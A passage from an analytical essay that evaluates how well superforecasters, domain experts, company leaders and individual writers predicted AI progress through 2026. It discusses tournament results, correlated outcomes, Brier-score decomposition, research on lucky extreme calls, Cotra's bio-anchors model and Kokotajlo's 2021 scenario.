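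The groups were not equally accurate on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts. The last row refers to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school pupils.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
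| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results surprised the experts, but they surprised the superforecasters more. How much they should lower our trust in superforecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes were related. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving faster than expected, so anyone who underestimated that improvement would probably miss all of them. If the four together count as only one typical question, the ratio falls to 2.8 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere between the two, probably nearer the lower one.

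Part of the experts' lead may have come from hearing about Minerva's MATH result in time, as Steinhardt suggests. The result appeared around the time the first forecasts were due. In that first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but the new forecasts were still too low.

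The experts did much better than the superforecasters on AI but scored about the same overall, so they must have done worse on other topics. Climate technology was one of them. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but they captured 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

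Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the many questions about slow-changing quantities and unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule is bound to fail on fast-rising benchmark scores and would have ruled out the Olympiad gold, yet it did at least as well as a typical superforecaster across all 38 questions. A forecaster can therefore have a respectable average and still fail completely on the questions where the regime is changing.

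The group's median forecasts did better than individuals by roughly one standard deviation, enough to lift someone from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of no change, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

Pooling is less help when everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose each person's error has variance s² and any two people's errors correlate at c. The average of n forecasts then has an error of variance

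s² [c + (1 − c)/n].

Averaging the forecasts of 100 people removes 99% of the variance in their errors if those errors are uncorrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging removes just under half, and adding another thousand people would hardly change that. Medians behave in much the same way. Almost everyone underestimated AI progress, so the group median was too low as well.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

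The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The public already knew about reasoning models and AI's Olympiad gold by then, so participants had far more warning than forecasters had in 2022. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of their forecasts fell well short of AI company leaders' predictions.

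FrontierMath is one of three measures that allow an early check. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, did not expect AI to score 97% until 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. A miss this large was avoidable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes volunteers with short timelines whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%.

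The median expert surveyed in late 2025 expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

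A reader's comment on the institute's post gives a reason to discount this example. The problem set had only 15 questions, so 33% means five correct answers. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. With 15 questions, chance alone could easily move a model's score by 12 percentage points in either direction. The forecast was about the best score by any model, so one model's lucky run was enough to settle it. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but not by the four or five years that the raw comparison suggests.

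METR's time horizon is a cleaner test. In April and May 2026, panel members predicted the longest time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

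The forecasters seem to have gone wrong on the growth rate. To rise from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.5 at the end of December, the time horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is close to the long-run pace that METR first reported in 2025, before the faster trend was clear. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours. Todd forecast six, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October considered that on track. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave a number that fitted the old regime two years after the apparent break. They may have had reasons other than extrapolating the old trend, such as expecting progress to slow.

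### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared how the main groups' forecasts had fared over the previous 18 months. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, though only slightly. As a rule of thumb, things that leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had thought extreme, also did well, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the speed it described.

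Todd's ranking of superforecasters below experts fits XPT and some of the early LEAP results. When the two groups disagreed in LEAP's late-2025 wave, the experts tended to predict more progress. The ranking fits the 2026 time-horizon forecasts less well, because the two groups did equally well on those. The verdict on company leaders is the least secure, since they did not answer a common list of questions. Their statements are informal and often vague, so a reviewer has to decide which ones count and when they have come true. Company leaders also have a commercial motive to promise fast progress, and they see models before anyone else.

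Todd's own forecasts had mixed results. In a March 2025 article, Todd projected where AI would be at the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. By Todd's count, about three of these informal projections were on track, and three or four underestimated progress. Todd later made five formal forecasts for LEAP. For three of them, the outcome was within the stated interval or heading there. The other two, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, greatly underestimated progress.

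Todd gives two causes: hedging between the old trend and the new one, and misreading early benchmark scores. When scores are low and growing by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but Todd had been treating it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately since.

Cotra's *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) scores personal forecasts made in January 2026. Cotra had named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. By mid-August, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel. It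 had managed one harder task, writing a publishable mathematics paper, "in spirit", since it had found the results but might not explain them well enough, and it was still far from being able to organise a wedding.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on schedule. The forecasts look more accurate if we simply count successes. Cotra gave five tasks an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implies about five successes by the end of December, and there were three or four by mid-August. The sample is small, and Cotra chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Still, these forecasts were made after the speed-up had begun, and they underestimated the pace only slightly.

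### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest misses came in research mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. Mathematicians have solved one of them without AI, the Poincaré conjecture. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, AI Impacts' 2023 respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem of this kind, which points to about 2050. Todd reports that the median in the December 2024 survey was about 2054.

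The expected date therefore moved a few years later between the surveys, while OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The respondents may have differed, and a few years is a small change in a forecast spanning decades. Still, we would expect this pattern if people were picking a date about 30 years away whenever they were asked, as Alexander suspected of the earlier surveys.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof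 of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model Claude. The 2024 respondents had forecast that a result of this kind would take 30 years, and it took two.

LEAP's members came closer. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In the written reasons included in the report on LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), those with high estimates pointed to Olympiad medals and rising FrontierMath scores, and noted that proofs can be checked. Those with low estimates replied that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many thought that solving one would need new concepts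 that current kinds of AI could not produce.

That argument was reasonable but wrong. Todd, who gave a 7% chance by December 2027, made a milder version of the same mistake by expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making original discoveries.

Some of the low estimates, however, reflected the rule for resolving the question rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took about seven for the Poincaré conjecture. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027 because this rule almost excluded a positive answer by then. He gave 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either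 group, and 80% for 2040.

Mayland's 2% will therefore probably get an excellent Brier score of 0.0004, although AI had solved two of the problems by November 2026. An expert who answered 50% by 2027 because AI was getting good at mathematics would score 0.25. Reading the rules closely is a forecasting skill, and the tournaments in the previous section rewarded it. But these scores would mislead someone who wants to know how capable AI will be, because they would rank Mayland above the expert who saw that AI was getting good at mathematics. Mayland's estimate for 2030 is more informative for this purpose, and it was well ahead of the field.

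Estimates of the chance that AI would soon solve a Millennium Problem stayed low almost until it happened. In June 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered and the question requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These forecasters were badly surprised within months, unless their question also required official recognition, in which case 5% was generous.

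Events with a 5% probability happen one time in 20, and one surprise alone would shift the odds only fourfold towards someone who had said 20%. This one carries more weight because forecasts of AI in mathematics had already missed in the same direction on MATH in 2022, on the Olympiad in 2025 and on FrontierMath in 2026. By summer 2026, a forecaster could have raised the estimate because of those errors.

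A few people did expect the rise in AI capabilities. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half". Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The solution came from a rival company, 20 months after Hassabis's statement. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a correct prediction in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". By contrast, the president of the Clay Institute said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any of the Millennium problems.

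Mayland called Hassabis's statement the biggest single influence on the forecast. The difficulty was deciding whether to believe a company's chief executive. A record in geopolitical forecasting might help with that, since such forecasting often involves judging what interested parties say. But most LEAP members who gave low estimates either didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk.

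### Superforecasters changed their minds faster

LEAP asked the same people in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. Answers were on a ten-point scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts' average rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's by only 0.07.

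The superforecasters had been too sceptical, but they noticed this and revised their forecasts about twice as far as the experts did, which might count in their favour. On some questions they now expect faster progress than the experts. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

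But the superforecasters also started further behind, so they may have revised more simply because they had more to correct. If both groups had read the same evidence as pointing to a level of about 8.24, and each had closed 53% of the distance, the superforecasters would have risen by 0.39 and the experts by 0.20, exactly as they did. This shows that the larger revision requires no special talent for learning. It doesn't prove that the groups updated in the same way, because one can always find two numbers that fit two results.

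Frequent revision in one direction can be a bad sign. If forecasters expect to raise their estimates next year, they should raise them now, so a good forecaster's revisions should average about zero over time. One upward revision after surprising news is fine, but a long series of them means the forecaster keeps giving too little weight to something, such as the chance that the faster trend will continue.

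Nobody can score the 2040 forecasts yet, so the superforecasters' near-term forecasts from the same survey are a better test. Their median forecast for METR's time horizon was 3.5 hours, six minutes more than the experts', and AI had almost reached 3.5 hours before the survey closed.

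## Was a forecaster right through skill, luck or a fixed outlook?

Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would soon pass one test after another has probably been right many times since. But forecasting questions about AI tend to come out the same way at the same time, so a long list of correct predictions is weaker evidence of skill than its length suggests. Someone who always expects fast progress, regardless of the evidence, would have much the same record.

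### One cause behind many outcomes

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when they test different abilities. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 configurations of recent models (each a model at one setting of reasoning effort) on twelve benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science questions to paid professional work. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single combined score accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.73 in its own collection of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

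When outcomes are related, a forecaster's record contains fewer separate tests than questions. If n outcomes have an average correlation of c, the effective sample size is

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

This follows from the earlier formula for averaging many people's errors, applied to one person's luck on many questions. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several members of each household, who tend to give similar answers. With 20 questions and c = 0.3, it gives 20/6.7, so the 20 questions carry about as much information as three independent ones.

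| Questions | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding questions of the same kind soon stops helping, because m cannot exceed 1/c. With the values of k estimated from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, reliability is 0.47 to 0.59 for 20 independent questions, but only 0.12 to 0.18 for three.

Nobody knows the right value of c for AI forecasts. It should depend on whether surprises occur together, so that when AI beats expectations in mathematics it also beats them in programming. The 0.7 or 0.8 found between benchmarks is not the right value, because it largely reflects newer models beating older ones on everything, which forecasters already expected. The repeated underestimates since 2022 suggest that surprises often do occur together. But progress in mathematics ran well ahead of Cotra's forecasts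 for 2026 while progress in logistics roughly matched them, which suggests a looser link.

*ForecastBench* (2024), a test of how well AI systems forecast, treats its questions as independent and acknowledges that this may overstate how confidently it can rank the systems. It presents the variety of subjects its questions cover as some reassurance, but a record made up entirely of AI questions offers much less.

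It also matters why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or companies may be paying to improve many separate abilities at once. The post finds slight evidence for the second in Anthropic's models, which were unusually good at computer-based agent tasks but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the second explanation is right, a forecaster with 20 correct calls has mainly been right that companies would keep spending, and a funding crisis could make all such forecasts wrong at once.

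### How a fixed outlook can look like skill

Suppose two people have no idea which AI events will happen. One gives an 80% chance to every question of the form "Will AI reach this level by that date?", and the other gives 20% to every one. In a period when 16 of 20 such events happen, the first person gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks good, and the second gets a poor score of 0.52. In a period when only four happen, their scores are reversed.

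MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains a standard way to split the Brier score that exposes this:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the share of events that happened. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Miscalibration measures how far the forecaster's probabilities were from how often the events happened. In the fast period, the person who always says 80% has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so their good score comes entirely from picking the right average.

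Tournaments can reward this kind of luck. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. When the forecasters ranged from perfect to fairly inaccurate, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best all gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while some of the many weaker forecasters happened to err in the direction of the outcomes. In another version, half the forecasters always erred upwards and half downwards, and some of these biased forecasters won when more or fewer events happened than expected. The paradox faded when even the best forecasters were fairly inaccurate, and real forecasters' errors are less independent than the simulated ones. Still, outcomes clearly lean one way in a contest about AI held during a surge.

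Political experts have shown the same pattern. An article quoted by the economist John Cochrane (2014) reports that in Tetlock's long study, the experts who foresaw the breakup of Yugoslavia also expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania that never happened.

### Three tests for a fixed outlook

A natural first test is to compare the forecaster with a simple rule that extends the existing trend. This is a demanding standard, since XPT participants on average failed to beat such a rule. Let b be the probability the rule gives to an event, b + ε the forecaster's probability, and X the outcome, 1 or 0. The forecaster's improvement over the rule on that question is

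2ε(X − b) − ε².

MacKay compares the ε² term to a stake and the other term to a payoff. If the rule gives 60% and the forecaster says 80%, the forecaster gains 0.12 when the event happens and loses 0.28 when it doesn't. Departing from the rule improves the forecaster's average score only if such events happen more than 70% of the time.

The rule has to be fixed in advance. For example, Todd's forecast of six hours for METR's time horizon was far above the old trend but roughly on the new one, so Todd deserves credit for choosing the right trend but not for beating it.

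A fixed rule can't identify every permanent optimist. When progress accelerates, someone who adds 20 percentage points to every trend-based probability will beat the old trend without understanding anything about the acceleration. So the second test is whether the person has ever correctly predicted that something would be slower than others expected or slower than the trend.

The record of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly passes this test. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Late that year Greenblatt judged that this had not happened, and gave only a 6% chance to Anthropic's forecast of extremely powerful AI by early 2027, mainly because it required progress far above trend. The 2027 forecast has not yet resolved, but the trend Greenblatt relied on was too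 slow. It implied that AI would do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours in May. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt also admits having expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. The ratio now seems to be about 20.

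A forecaster who always expects fast AI progress should mostly miss by predicting faster progress than occurs. Greenblatt and Cotra both take fast progress seriously, but in most of their recent misses, progress was faster than they predicted. They may have other faults, such as staying too close to an old trend, but their misses don't fit a fixed expectation that everything will happen soon.

The forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in early 2025 have since moved their timelines both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timeline forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose review of the Good Judgment Project appears above, moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers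 back to late 2029 during that year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave an earlier date for him, mid-2028. FutureSearch had been the most conservative contributor, and by January 2026 the others had moved closer to its date of 2032. Ranking the group that month would therefore have favoured FutureSearch more than ranking it in April.

The third test is accuracy on questions where optimistic forecasts turned out wrong, but it is easy to apply unfairly. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of ten events and seven happen. Judged only on the three that didn't, the forecaster looks much worse than a permanent sceptic who said 10%. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) shows that grouping forecasts by what happened makes even perfectly calibrated forecasts look biased. The fairer method is to group forecasts by what the forecaster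 predicted and then check the outcomes in each group.

We can also use all the questions and ask whether the forecaster's optimism was in the right places. The average payoff in the formula above splits into two parts:

average of ε(X − b) = (average ε)(average surprise) + covariance of ε and the surprise,

where the surprise is X − b. The first part rewards a general lean in the direction that events took. A single surge in AI can determine it for every question at once, so it's the part that effective sample size shrinks most. The covariance rewards knowing where progress would beat the trend and where it would fall short. It is zero for anyone who adds the same amount to every probability.

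Few published AI forecasts allow this test. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 used the same two probabilities, 80% and 20%, in all five areas, so we can't tell from the probabilities whether Cotra expected more progress in mathematics than in logistics. The XPT's experts were more optimistic, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This pattern is suggestive, because we would expect it if specialists tend to be optimistic about their own fields.

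### Denrell and Fang on people who call extreme events

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) provides the best-known evidence against trusting people because of one spectacular success. It argues that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, and supports this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists.

Suppose two forecasters see the same noisy signal about an outcome, such as next year's inflation, and the noise varies as much as the outcome itself. The best forecast is half the signal, because on average half of any unusual reading is noise. The good forecaster halves the signal, and the bad one uses all of it. If the outcome and the noise follow bell curves, the bad forecaster's average squared error is twice as large. Yet the bad forecaster correctly calls 64% of booms, meaning outcomes more than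 two standard deviations above normal, while the good one calls only 6%. Anyone who counts famous successes will therefore choose the wrong person. Counting false alarms would help, because only 19% of the bad forecaster's boom calls come true, against 61% of the good one's.

The economists' data came from the *Wall Street Journal*'s regular survey of about 50 forecasters between July 2002 and July 2005. *That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) explains that an outcome counted as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average forecast. Economists with more correct extreme forecasts had worse records overall. According to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed actual outcomes by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, ranked first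 in one round after visiting a maker of $250 jeans that couldn't meet demand and concluding that people had money to spend. Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two rounds.

Denrell reports that in the experiments, too, people who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that people who read too much into a signal make bold predictions more often. Fang applies the warning to people who predict a successful disruptive technology as well as to those who predict market crashes.

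Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared the best possible forecast with a deliberately bad one that added a large constant to it. Across all outcomes, the bad forecast's average squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the best. On the highest 5% of outcomes, though, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12.

A post on the trading blog Daily Speculations objects that the survey evidence covers only three years and that the measure is biased by construction. The post gives the correlation between extreme successes and average error as 0.53. The measure does favor bold forecasts, which is Denrell and Fang's point, but the correlation therefore partly reflects how they counted successes. A correlation of 0.53 also explains only about 28% of the differences in accuracy, so some people with bold successes may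 still be good forecasters.

The finding implies that an early call on the AI surge is little reason by itself to trust a forecaster, and that we should also look for the forecaster's failed bold predictions. It doesn't imply that people who made the call are worse than average, because in Denrell and Fang's setting the consensus was a good forecast and departing from it was usually a mistake. The consensus on AI was too low for years, so forecasts above it were often closer to the truth.

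A forecast can be extreme compared with other people's opinions or with the data, and the difference matters. Sohn's forecast was far from both the consensus and any solid evidence. Many of the early AI forecasts were far from the consensus because they followed a measured trend that most people refused to extend. Denrell makes a similar allowance for the election forecaster Nate Silver, who correctly called all 50 states in 2012. Denrell thinks Silver said much the same as others, but more precisely, and seems to be a good predictor.

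A forecaster's later predictions can help show whether an early success came from skill, luck or a fixed outlook. The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for foreseeing the financial crisis of 2008. According to Keohane, Roubini then predicted that oil would stay below $40 throughout 2009 and that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 that year. Oil ended the year near $80 and the index above 1,115. Both predictions were too pessimistic, as we would expect from a fixed outlook.

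### Judging the person or the method

A forecast that comes with an explicit model can be checked in more detail than a bare probability. The best-documented case in AI is Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated when AI would match human abilities, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence). Cotra estimated the computing power needed to train such a system in several ways, for instance from the computing capacity of the human brain, and took a weighted average. In the report's model, AGI becomes likely when "effective compute", the computing power available for training multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, reaches that amount.

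Cotra's central date was in the 2050s, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, finds that the model's structure held up better than its date. As the model assumed, AI improved mainly through more computing power, and better algorithms acted like a multiplier on it. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were also fairly close. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 30% a year and later data put at about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

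A rough calculation shows why the growth rate of effective compute mattered so much. If effective compute had to grow by a factor of a trillion, that would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and under 12 at 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the estimate of the computing power needed would move the date by less than two years at the slower rate. Critics spent much of their effort on the strange-looking anchors, such as the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution, but these hardly affected the result.

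Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms would improve came mainly from a study of image classifiers with six data points, and Cotra wrote that this part of the model had received the least attention. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra estimated, and criticised the model for using single values instead of ranges. Using single values probably made the model overconfident, since it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate.

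When John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, it gave a forecast of 2030. Astral Codex Ten counts this as a success for the approach, but so far the forecast matches only current opinion, which may also be wrong. The article concedes that the choice of anchors may have been lucky. The model also had no term for the extra computing that reasoning models use to answer questions, though the article doubts that this explains much of the error.

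Still, an explicit method has an advantage after a change of regime, because anyone can replace an outdated input and see what follows, as Crox did. If a person with a good record only states a probability, nobody else can tell which part of it depends on the old conditions. Judging by the model's record, Cotra deserves a lot of credit for the structure and less for the choice of inputs, and someone using the model today mostly needs the structure. On a new question with no model, such as how a government will react to an AI accident, the forecast depends entirely on the forecaster's own judgment, which we can assess only from that person's record.

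### When company leaders forecast their own products

Company leaders have done fairly well in Todd's comparison, overestimating progress only slightly. But they were forecasting during a surge, when habitual optimists do best. They also had reasons to be optimistic in public whatever they believed, because their forecasts can attract investors and staff. Denrell and Fang chose their survey of economists partly because those forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions.

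The rewards for being right are also much larger than the penalties for being wrong. Tichy describes how someone who predicts a financial crisis gets attention and book sales if it comes, while few people remember the prediction if it doesn't. A leader who promises a breakthrough and a critic who predicts that the AI boom will collapse are in similar positions.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. Greenblatt compares three statements about what Anthropic calls "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In a 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic formally advised the US government that it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. The company's blog post about that advice said "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. If we read these as probabilities of 25%, 50%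 and 80%, their Brier penalties are 0.06, 0.25 and 0.64 if no such system arrives in time, and the order reverses if one does. The company's score therefore depends on which statement the scorer chooses.

Companies' forecasts can also be hard to tell apart from their plans. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki gave March 2028 as the company's internal goal for an automated AI researcher, and said the date might be quite wrong. A goal like this affects what the company builds, so it is some evidence about the future even if nobody involved expects to meet it on time.

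A claim is weaker evidence when the person making it has a motive to exaggerate, though it may still be true. Suppose a leader would announce an imminent breakthrough 90% of the time when one is close and 60% of the time when it isn't. The announcement then raises the odds of a breakthrough by a factor of only 1.5. If the leader would make the claim only 10% of the time when no breakthrough was close, the factor would be nine. Leaders are less likely to make a specific, dated claim when no breakthrough is close, because its failure would be obvious. Hassabis's statement that Google DeepMind was within 18 months of solving a Millennium problem was specific and dated, so it deserved more weight than the industry's general talk of powerful AI.

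## Do good forecasts of AI capabilities carry over to its economic and political effects?

People who forecast AI's capabilities well have had mixed results forecasting its economic effects and poor results forecasting its effects on politics and public opinion. Nardo argues roughly this, but the evidence is thin. It consists mainly of a survey, a yearly list of predictions and two scenarios with the same lead author, and the forecasters graded much of it themselves.

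### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023 that followed from it, and continued this way to 2026. He expected events to diverge from the story quickly.

Kokotajlo's essay predicting the world in 2026 diverged from reality less than he expected. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he explained that he had kept asking what the obvious next step would be. Companies could train a text-predicting model to hold a conversation, then to write notes to itself before answering, and then to work with other models that check the results. These steps correspond to chatbots, reasoning models and agents, and he also got the years roughly right.

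According to Nardo, the essay's successful claims were mostly technical and its failed ones mostly political or cultural. This pattern is less clear when the main claims are sorted by subject first.

| Subject | Held up | Did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Chatbots, then models that reason in notes, then agents; the size of 2024's largest training run | Agents that learn by playing Diplomacy and video games |
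| Economy | Revenue repays training costs by 2023; no visible effect on world growth | New factories ease the chip shortage in 2024; chatbot growth slows that year |
| Politics and culture | A US–China fight over chips; arguments about chatbots' feelings, with companies shaping the answers | A wave of AI propaganda; an internet split into ideological territories; a Harris victory in 2024 |

Some of Kokotajlo's correct predictions had the wrong dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that he placed the chip battle in 2024, but the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. The technical failure also had an economic cause. He told Collier that he should have done more arithmetic on the business side, because processing video is expensive and an AI that plays Minecraft with its users would bring in little money.

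Nardo's list of successes includes an economic forecast, about revenue, and a cultural one, about chatbots talking about their feelings. The four failed predictions concern propaganda, the divided internet, personalised censorship and political persuasion. All four depend on the assumption that AI would give governments and companies much more control over what people believe, so they are closer to one failed prediction than to four.

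An independent check, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. It found 19 fully correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven wrong. The evaluator thought the specific technical claims were generally more accurate than those about society, but this was an impression from skimming the list. The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition.

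The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. This could be because the later predictions looked further ahead, or because their subject matter changed, since the material on propaganda and censorship first appears in the chapter on 2024. Graders disagree even about technical predictions. Kokotajlo wrote that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024, which the evaluator lists among the most impressive predictions and Collier counts as a miss.

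### Why the propaganda forecast failed

In 2021, Kokotajlo noticed that many technology companies leaned left and used content moderation to influence public debate. He assumed they would continue, AI would make them better at it, and conservatives would respond by building their own internet. In the essay, Mormons create a "Christian Coalition" network with its own email, social media and payment system. In reality, many companies became more neutral, some supported Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter.

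This is the clearest example of the problem Nardo describes. Kokotajlo extended a trend in corporate politics much as he had extended the trend in computing power, but the political trend reversed. He foresaw a backlash, but he expected the companies' opponents to leave their platforms and didn't expect the companies to change course.

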